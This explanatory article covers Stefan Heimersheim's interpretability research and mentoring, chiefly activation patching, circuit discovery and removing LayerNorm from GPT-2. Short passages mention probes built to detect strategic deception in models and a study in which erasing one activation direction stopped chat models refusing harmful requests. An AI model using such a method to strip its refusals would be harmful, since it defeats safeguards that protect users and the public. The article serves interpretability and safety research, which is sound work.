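# Stefan Heimersheim's interpretability research and mentoring

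## Heimersheim's career and mentoring, and the concepts the research uses

Stefan Heimersheim is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. He works on language models, which predict how a text continues. Developers train these models instead of programming them, so nobody writes down the steps that lead to a model's output. Heimersheim aims to find a model's "true features", the units and abstractions it uses in its computations, which may differ from the concepts a human would look for.

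Heimersheim's motive for this research is safety. In posts on the forum LessWrong, he argues that a complete list of the features active in a model at a given moment would come close to mind-reading, and could give people substantial confidence that the model's aims are the intended ones. He calls this a shortcut, since listing the features may be easier than working out every step that connects them. He wants methods that take no human concepts as input, because a more capable model may use concepts that no human has. If such a method worked on every model from GPT-2 to GPT-5, he would expect it to work on the next one too, because new concepts give no obvious reason for the network's mathematical structure to change. That seems plausible, though it presupposes a method that already works. One commenter objected that the true features may not be found in a model's internal vectors. Heimersheim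 replied that the known arguments mostly count against methods that depend on a dataset, and he conceded that no real network will be perfectly "clean".

### Career

Heimersheim came to the field from astronomy. According to FAR.AI's profile page *Stefan Heimersheim*, his Cambridge PhD dealt with Bayesian inference and 21-centimetre cosmology, which studies the early universe through a radio signal from hydrogen. In the winter of 2022–23 he was a scholar at MATS, a programme that trains new AI alignment researchers under experienced mentors. His cohort spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley. During the programme he wrote a beginners' tutorial, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2023), and co-wrote *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (February 2023) under the supervision of Neel Nanda, who later headed Google DeepMind's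 mechanistic interpretability team.

Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the same cohort, later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Heimersheim was publishing from there by July 2024. He then moved to FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, and stayed until February 2026. FAR.AI now lists him as a Member of Technical Staff at Google DeepMind.

During these years, Heimersheim also worked on topics outside his three lines of research on patching, LayerNorm and perturbation. In January 2025, he and colleagues announced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts instead of splitting the vectors the network computes. With Hobbhahn and two other colleagues, he trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to detect strategic deception. ML Anthology (*Heimersheim, Stefan*) lists the resulting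 paper under ICML 2025. He is also one of the 29 co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved questions.

### Mentoring

Much of Heimersheim's research since 2024 comes from programmes in which he supervised newcomers. He wrote *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (2024) with five participants at LASR Labs, a London research programme. It examines how far one can alter a model's internal vectors before its output changes much. Participants in MARS and SPAR, two mentoring programmes for AI safety research, wrote *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which removes a normalisation step from GPT-2 models. Ferreira da Silva, a fellow at Pivotal Research, wrote the most recent of these papers with Heimersheim. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction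 in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models respond differently to changes along feature directions.

| Programme | Mentees | Resulting paper |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | Jett Janiak, Jacek Karwowski, C. S. Mangat, G. Giglemiani, N. Petrova | Stable regions (2024) |
| MARS and SPAR | Luca Baroni, Joachim Schaeffer, and two co-authors with the forum names submarat and galvsk | LayerNorm removal (2025) |
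| Pivotal Research | Francisco Ferreira da Silva | Feature-specific error correction (2026) |

In 2026, Heimersheim advertised two projects for the nine-week summer fellowship, whose cohort started in London on 29 June. The preprint of the Pivotal paper is dated 25 June, so the paper did not come out of that fellowship. Ferreira da Silva lists his position as Senior Fellow, and Heimersheim calls him a mentee.

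It is less clear whether Heimersheim has also mentored at MATS. For summer 2024, when he was at Apollo, MATS names only 17 of its 40 mentors, and he is not one of them. Lee Sharkey led Apollo's interpretability stream. He told applicants in MATS's *AI Interpretability* that other Apollo staff might help with supervision, but did not name any.

For the Pivotal places, Heimersheim expected most applicants to know transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and to have spent more than 40 hours on related interpretability projects. But he encouraged researchers and engineers from other fields, such as a neuroscience postdoc, to apply even with little interpretability experience. Nanda's MATS stream required no prior knowledge of interpretability, though such knowledge was a plus.

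Heimersheim advises mentees to build papers around the plot or result that is easiest to explain. During his own PhD he wanted to fit all his data into his figures, and he has noticed the same habit in mentees. He argues that the first figure should let readers decide at a glance whether to read on, and that the detail can go into appendices. He adds that simplicity makes cherry-picking harder, because a convoluted metric leaves readers wondering whether the obvious one failed. The 2026 paper's central measure, an exponent fitted to a curve, takes some explaining, but its main plot is easy to understand, with most candidate features above a line at 2 and the controls clustered around it.

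### How a language model completes a sentence

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, can predict the natural next word, "Mary", after "After John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the milk to". This example is adapted from a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research.

The model cuts the text into **tokens**, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, as *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) describes. In the example, nearly every word is one token. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries, and the model adds information about the token's position.

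These vectors are the start of the **residual stream**, the running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are a standard source for this way of describing a transformer. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If x is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, then

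x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (the MLP's output)

and x″ enters the next layer. Nothing overwrites the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added. Before each block, a step called LayerNorm centres and rescales the vector that the block receives. An **activation** is any such vector that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

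**Attention heads** move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. At the last token, "to", a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can copy the name to where the model makes its prediction. The **MLP** works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768 entries. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

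After the last layer the model converts the vector at "to" into **logits**, one score z for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Interpretability researchers often track the difference between the logits of two answers. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ ≈ 20.

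Two further measures compare predictions. **Cross-entropy loss** is −ln p(correct token), averaged over many tokens. A model that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on this token, and at 0.3 the loss rises to 1.20. **KL divergence** compares two whole distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

Suppose someone alters the model. Before the change, it gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.3. Afterwards, "Mary" still has 0.6, but "John" has 0.3 and the other tokens share 0.1 in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence is 0.22, but a test that measured only the loss on "Mary" would miss the change because that loss stays the same.

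### Circuits

A **circuit** is a small set of model components that accounts for a large part of some behaviour and carries out an algorithm a person can understand. Researchers at Redwood Research found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the John and Mary sentence. The TransformerLens tutorial reduces this circuit to three steps: identify the names in the sentence, identify which name occurs twice, and predict the other one.

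Heimersheim's MATS project found a circuit of the same kind in a smaller model, with four layers and no MLPs. The model's task was to continue the documentation of a Python function. For example, if the function's arguments are "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the documentation has already covered "load" and "size", the model should predict "files". It was right on about 75% of such prompts. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces one route to the answer. Two heads carry information about "size" forward to the next argument in the function's definition, "files". One of these heads also finds "size" in the documentation and copies information about it to the final position. In the last layer, two heads match the information at these two positions to locate "files" and copy it to the output.

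The circuit recovered at most half of the four-layer model's performance, and one of its heads did different jobs at different places in the prompt. Heimersheim now expects full circuit analysis to get gradually worse as models grow, which helps explain his interest in listing features first.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A **feature** is a unit of information that a model represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. If GPT-2 represents "female name" this way, there is a unit vector d such that the projection of the activation x onto d (the dot product x·d) is large at "Mary" and small at "John". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper from the summer 2024 MATS cohort by Andy Arditi and colleagues, gives good evidence that some directions matter. In 13 open chat models, erasing one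 direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Single neurons would be more convenient to study than directions, but many of them respond to unrelated things, such as cars and dogs. The **superposition** hypothesis explains this by proposing that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it typically have a cosine of only about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude, so far more than 768 can coexist with little overlap. This overlap causes interference, so reading off "female name" also picks up a few per cent of every other active feature. With 20 others active at equal strength and in random directions, the noise is roughly 0.16 of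 the signal, which a model can tolerate as long as few features are active at once.

The superposition hypothesis remains in dispute. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the evidence for it indirect. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many neurons that seemed to have several meanings have only one when interpreted properly. Heimersheim accepts that neurons may be cleaner than people thought, but still considers superposition more likely than not, because language models seem to perform more independent computations, including fact lookups, than they have neurons. He also objects that some of the contrary experiments reduce a layer to ten neurons, where theory would not predict superposition. He distinguishes the storage of many features from computation in superposition, the stronger claim that a network computes more functions than it has non-linear units.

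If superposition is real, somebody has to find the directions. The most common tool is the **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, the vᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and only a few of the coefficients fᵢ(x) are nonzero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions. At "Mary", an SAE might use one direction for female names and another for the second item in a pair. Researchers add these labels after training by looking at the texts on which each direction is active.

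SAEs find directions that people can interpret, but the results depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that single entries can often be split into others, as when one for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Which of these the model computes with, if any, is hard to determine. Sharkey raised the same problem with MATS applicants, asking how one could tell whether a network uses the features in a dictionary or whether the method can merely recover them. Heimersheim's perturbation experiments approach this problem by pushing an activation in a chosen direction and measuring how strongly the later layers respond.

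## How to run and interpret activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Jett Janiak used it in early 2023 to find the docstring circuit. They replaced one part of the prompt at a time with random words, saved the model's activations on the altered prompt, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. They first patched the residual stream at each layer and token position. When the altered word was the correct answer, this showed at which layer information about it reached the final position. Patching one attention head at a time then identified the two heads that moved it there.

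A search like this takes a great many patches. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Heimersheim was one of the five authors. ACDC treats the model as a graph G, in which each edge carries one component's output to another component. It works backwards from the output and prunes the graph to a smaller one, H. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, on which the model has no reason to show the behaviour. It deletes the edge if

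KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the docstring task, ACDC reduced 1,377 edges to 34, close to the 37 in the circuit found by hand. But its results were sensitive to the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts.

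*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice from experience on how to make such choices. The forum version describes it as the two researchers' opinions on best practice. They support the advice with invented circuits, findings from other papers and one illustrative plot from GPT-2 medium, so it is not a benchmark of patching methods. They had shared an earlier draft with MATS scholars in July 2023.

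### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know which MLP layers help a model to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The guide's example uses a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the MLP outputs.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the output of one MLP layer with the saved one.
3. Check how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
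4. Repeat for every MLP layer.

If a patch moves the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched output carried information about the landmark that later layers use.

A cruder method is ablation, which sets an activation to zero. The activation may also encode that the text is English or that the sentence states a location. Zeroing it removes all of this information at once, and losing any of it could change the output. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts share a language and sentence type, so patching between them preserves both. To find where the model represents the language, one could instead patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro". Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching tends to leave the model in a more normal state than ablation does.

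*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents the landmark example to beginners in a browser tool where users drag an activation from one run to the other. In the paper's study of 61 non-experts, it was unclear whether PatchLens users learned more than users of an existing teaching tool, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 people in the other group.

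### Denoising and noising

The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest. **Denoising** copies a clean activation into the run on the corrupted prompt and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. **Noising** copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda's main warning is that these tests can give different results for the same component.

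Two small circuits show why. Suppose component C combines the signals from A and B, and only C affects the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A only | 1 AND 0 = 0, no recovery | 1 OR 0 = 1, full recovery |
| Noise A only | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour breaks | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change |

B behaves like A, and patching C has an effect in all four cases. So noising finds every component of the AND circuit, while denoising finds only C. For the OR circuit, the results are reversed. The guide's text on the OR circuit has "denoising" in two places where it should have "noising". In a real transformer, an attention head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and two heads that do the same job resemble an OR gate.

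Heimersheim and Nanda's longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, detects the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising either word's embedding, the head's output or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising only the head doesn't restore the completion because "Peace" is still missing, and denoising only "Peace" fails because "Nobel" is missing. But denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", because its saved value comes from the clean run and already includes the head's contribution. A successful denoising patch late in the model therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information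 passes through. It doesn't show that the earlier components are unimportant.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas **path patching** changes only what one chosen component receives from another. In the Nobel circuit, one can restore the answer by denoising just two paths at the same time, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. With noising, one can corrupt every path except those two and the path from the head to the neuron. Path patching can also distinguish two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result.

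Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving to single components and finally to paths. In large models, attribution patching can speed up the search by estimating the effects of many patches from gradients.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If both prompts are questions about which country a person leads, one about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching will not find the components that make the model answer with a country.

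In the John and Mary sentence, the names come in the order John, Mary, John, and the answer is "Mary", the second name listed. Small changes to the names trace different things:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes "John", the first name listed | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes "John", still the second name listed | The answer's identity only |
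| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names change and none occurs twice | All components that depend on the names |

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like the first two, which help identify what each component represents. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then noises all components outside the circuit at once and checks that the behaviour persists. The result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

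### Backup heads and negative heads

In the John and Mary circuit, "name mover" heads copy the answer to the final position. When researchers ablate one of them, a **backup head** that normally contributes little can partly replace it, so the name mover looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this manageable because the compensation is incomplete. They cite an earlier estimate that backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the correct answer's logit would still lower that logit by 0.6, which is a fairly large effect.

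**Negative heads** are harder to deal with. These heads consistently push the model away from the right answer, so noising them improves performance. Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 5 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and the negative heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only 60% of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also scores 3, so it looks complete. With all the helpful heads, it would score 5 and seem better than the model.

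The guide calls this an unsolved problem. KL divergence helps because it penalises a circuit for being either more or less confident than the model, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task. In the ACDC experiments, Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence to recover the negative heads of the John and Mary circuit, but only with a very low threshold, at which ACDC kept 443 edges and many heads that the original researchers had not reported. When they used logit difference, they didn't find the negative heads at any threshold.

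### Metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several metrics, since each is cheap compared with running the model. The main options are:

| Metric | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Roughly linear, and cancels effects shared by both answers | Can rise when a patch merely damages the model |
| Log probability of the right answer | Tracks relative changes in probability | Flattens out near 100%, and rises if all names become likelier |
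| Probability | Easy to understand | The same change in logits can look large or small |
| Accuracy | Measures whether the model gets the answer right | Misses changes that do not cross a threshold |
| KL divergence | Compares the whole output | Includes changes irrelevant to the task |

Where the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and a fixed addition there changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. With only two candidate answers and a logit difference d, the right answer has probability

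p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If d starts at −1, a component that adds 2 to d raises p from 27% to 73%. If d starts at −6, the same component raises p from 0.25% to only 1.8%. Measured by probability, the component seems decisive in the first case and negligible in the second. The GPT-2 medium plot, for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, shows a similar pattern around layer 17, where a modest rise in logit difference becomes a jump in probability.

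On a harder version of the docstring task, the docstring circuit preserves much of the model's behaviour when judged by accuracy, but the logit difference suggests that it has lost most of its ability to favour the right answer. The intact model chose the right argument for 56% of prompts, compared with 42% when only eight heads were left unpatched and 17% for guessing. Conmy and colleagues found that with those eight heads, the average logit difference between the right argument and the highest-scoring wrong one fell from 0.48 to −0.62.

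In denoising experiments, logit difference can be seriously misleading because it can count damage to the model as recovery. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, with a logit difference of, say, −4, compared with +4 in the clean run. A patch that breaks the model and makes both answers equally likely raises the difference to 0. This is halfway between the corrupted and clean values, so it counts as 50% recovery even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at each answer separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this, reporting the log probabilities of both answers alongside the logit difference for 160 prompt pairs in Qwen3-4B.

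The preference for logit difference probably suits a person inspecting a single patch, who wants to know which answer it affected. KL divergence probably suits an algorithm like ACDC, which prunes thousands of edges, and in the ACDC paper Heimersheim and his co-authors called it the least flawed metric they had tried. Pruning can raise the logit difference above the model's own value, and KL divergence counts this as an error. When compared with the hand-found John and Mary circuit, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance.

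### Tests and criticism since 2025

Researchers now treat noising and denoising as standard options. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues turned the gate argument into a search method. They added a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, and ran noising and denoising together on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. But the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues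 concede that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

The most direct criticism comes from Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They agree that noising and denoising are different tests, but argue that AND and OR gates cover too few of the ways in which components interact. For a component M, with performance measured by logit difference, they compare

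N = (clean run) − (clean run with M noised)

D = (corrupted run with M denoised) − (corrupted run)

I = N − D

The interaction I measures how much M's effect depends on the rest of the model. For one input of the AND gate above, N = 1 and D = 0, so I = +1. I is −1 for the OR gate and 0 for an ADDER gate.

In GPT-2 small, one name mover head had a denoising effect of D = 2.58 but a noising effect of only N = 0.29, about a ninth as large. This gap makes the guide's reassurance about backup heads look optimistic. The head ranked first of all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Four backup heads that ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising ranked between 15th and 128th by noising.

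However, a negative I doesn't prove that two heads back each other up. Three of those four backup heads had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact, which a simple OR gate would not predict. A positive I is also ambiguous, because it occurs both in heads that detect the repeated name and in negative heads, and only the former fit the AND picture. These results are a good reason not to infer a gate from two patching scores. The guide's practical advice still largely holds, since Heimersheim and Nanda offered the gates as a simplified picture and already recommended testing both directions.

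Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that I shrinks when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations. When they only swapped the names in the John and Mary task, the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.92. This fell to 0.51 when they replaced all the names so that none repeated, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. But with swapped names, noising ranked all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, outside the top 26. Replacing all the names moved one of them to second. These results support the advice to try several corruptions, since close agreement between noising and denoising may only mean that the prompts were too similar to reveal part of the circuit.

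Another objection is that a patch may produce the right output by a route the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction instead of a whole activation. Suppose direction u differs between the prompts but later layers ignore it, while direction w affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along (u + w)/√2 picks up the difference in u and writes half of it along w. The output changes, although the model was using neither direction to distinguish the prompts. Other researchers disputed how often this occurs in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) later found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that only some of these shifts are harmless.

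Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, but an unnatural activation could switch them on. Methods that train a direction to produce the desired output often worked through these pathways. In a task about gendered pronouns, when the pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of such a method's successes came mainly through them.

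In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring because much patching research uses these models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one trained method on one grammar task, after Liu and Chen had prevented the method from using the directions the model was known to use. Their test is also unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures do not rule out hidden routes that depend on such combinations.

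## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A component's effect on the logit difference is only roughly fixed, partly because LayerNorm (LN) rescales the residual stream before each block and before the model computes its logits. In 2024, Heimersheim showed that GPT-2 small can work without LN after brief further training. A year later, he and four mentees extended the result to GPT-2 XL.

### Why LayerNorm complicates interpretation

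GPT-2 small has 25 LN steps, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the logits. Each takes a vector x with H entries and computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ = (1/H) Σ xₕ

σ = √((1/H) Σ (xₕ − μ)² + ε)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Most of this formula is linear, so researchers can merge it into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. If the next step multiplies by a matrix W, they can build γ into W and add the constant βW to the bias. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so they can merge it in the same way. They can't merge the division by σ, because σ depends on the vector itself and so differs from token to token.

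A small example shows the consequence. Suppose the final residual stream has four entries and two components write to it. A writes (3, −3, 3, −3) and B writes (4, 4, −4, −4). Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), with σ = 5. Suppose also that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the dot product of the normalised vector with (1.25, −1.25, 1.25, −1.25). B is perpendicular to this direction, so it seems irrelevant to the answer:

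- With both components, the logit difference is 15/5 = 3.
- With A alone, σ falls to 3 and the logit difference is 15/3 = 5.

Removing B therefore makes "Mary" about 150 times as probable as "John", up from about 20 times. In a real model, every component influences almost every later one through σ in this way, which makes it hard to isolate a circuit.

Researchers usually get around this by freezing σ at its value from the actual run. With σ frozen at 5, A contributes 3 and B contributes 0, whatever else is in the stream. Heimersheim wanted a model for which this simplification is exact. He also wanted to know whether LN does important computation of its own, since toy networks can use it as their only non-linearity.

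### Replacing σ with a constant

A constant can replace σ only if σ is fairly stable. In 2023, Heimersheim and Alex Turner had measured the norm (length) of residual stream vectors, which is proportional to σ when the mean is zero. In GPT-2 XL the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. They favoured the explanation that a block receives only the rescaled stream, so it cannot easily cancel old information but can outweigh it by writing something larger. At any given layer, however, σ varied little between tokens, apart from the first token and the markers that separate documents. This suggested that each LN could have its own constant, with a second one for the exceptions.

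Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. Freezing every LN at once broke the model beyond repair. Its loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens would give 10.8. He therefore removed the LNs gradually while training the model further on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's original training data. The loss jumped after removals, sometimes to about 20, and then recovered. His best run went as follows:

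1. Train for 200 steps with every LN active. Each step covers about 490,000 tokens.
2. Freeze the LN before each MLP, one layer every 20 steps.
3. Do the same for the inputs that determine where attention heads look, and then for the inputs that determine what they copy. The second group is more sensitive, so it comes later and with gaps of 30 steps.
4. Freeze the final LN at step 1,040.
5. Drop the separate constants for end-of-text markers at step 1,060 and for first tokens at step 1,160.

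A typical run used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. Heimersheim compared the best model with a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LNs:

| Model | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN removed | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| Original GPT-2 small | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |

The Pile is a more varied text collection that includes code and legal documents. The control is the fairer comparison, since fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on OpenWebText. The paper's text attributes the 30.0% to the original model, but its results table gives that figure for the control. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible of four endings, so guessing gives 25%. A half-point difference between models this close to chance is little evidence that one is better.

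A loss gap of 0.05 means that the model without LayerNorm typically gives the correct token about 5% less probability. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. He would not expect a company to accept that penalty in a product, but his aim was a language model that is easier to study.

### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

The method failed on the two larger GPT-2 models because gradients exploded during training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues got it to work on all four sizes. Joachim Schaeffer and Marat Subkhankulov, who had joined through MARS, scaled up the removal. Luca Baroni and Galvin Khara, from SPAR, ran the interpretability experiments.

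Their LessWrong post about the project reports that the 2024 code had a bug and did not treat first tokens separately in the intended way. Fixing it made removal smoother, but dropping the special treatment at the end then almost always wrecked the model. The team made two other changes. They kept recalculating each constant during training and fixed it only at the moment of removal, because σ drifts as the weights change. They also added an auxiliary loss:

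L_aux = λ · mean[(σ − σ̂)²]

Here σ is measured at the final LN for every token, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ̂ is the average σ of ordinary tokens, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. Because the penalty covers all tokens, it also pulls the σ of those excluded tokens towards this average.

The filtered Pile in the next table leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and control characters.

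| Model | Steps | OpenWebText loss, control → LN-free | Filtered Pile loss, control → LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124M parameters) | 300 | 3.013 → 3.080 | 2.811 → 2.876 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 → 2.764 | 2.572 → 2.635 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 → 2.638 | 2.507 → 2.516 |
| XL (1.5B parameters) | 800 | 2.480 → 2.505 | 2.382 → 2.399 |

GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed less than three times as much data. Its run took 26 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for the small model. The procedure remained unstable, and the team sometimes had to restart from saved checkpoints.

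On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free XL model has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for its control. Three of the 10,000 test sequences are responsible for the high mean, and the median loss is close to the original model's (1.09 against 1.01). Those three sequences must have an average loss of roughly 400,000 per token to raise the mean that far. In each of them, the failure started at a form feed, tab or newline directly after a line break, a combination absent from the fine-tuning data. Later in the sequence, the losses became enormous and mostly stayed that way. An ordinary LN limits such failures by rescaling each vector to a standard size, however large it has become. The LN-free model divides by a constant instead, which is probably why a few odd tokens could raise the loss so much.

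### Interpretability tests on the LN-free models

**Direct logit attribution** estimates a component's direct contribution to a logit by dividing the component's output by the σ from the actual run and multiplying the result by the matrix that produces the logits. Measuring the true direct effect requires subtracting the component from the final stream, recalculating σ and comparing the logit with its original value. In the example above, direct logit attribution gives B a score of 0, but B's true direct effect is 3 − 5 = −2.

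Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences. On average, it was 49% as large as the true effect in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the LN-free model. The error in the LN-free model must be zero because that model has no σ to recalculate. The 49% is more informative because it suggests that a standard method can be very inaccurate in an ordinary GPT-2, although the confidence interval is wide (30% to 66%).

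**Attribution patching**, the shortcut that the patching guide recommends for searching large models, did not benefit. It predicts the effect of patching an activation a from the gradient of the metric f:

Δ ≈ ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effects of patches, and requires two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Researchers had blamed LN for much of its inaccuracy. Scaling the whole residual stream doesn't change LN's output, so the gradient in that direction is zero, and the approximation can miss the effect of a large patch. But on 480 prompts of the John and Mary type, attribution patching was no more accurate in the LN-free GPT-2 small than in the control. The average change per layer was −0.026, where a positive number would mean an improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The main errors must come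 from other non-linear steps, such as the MLPs or the attention weights.

Removing LN also changed how the models process the first token. In GPT-2 medium, that token's norm normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LN it stays between about 300 and 500, like the norms of other tokens, even in runs without the auxiliary loss. Large first-token norms are thought to help create attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token for no obvious reason. But the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so something else must sustain most of the sinks.

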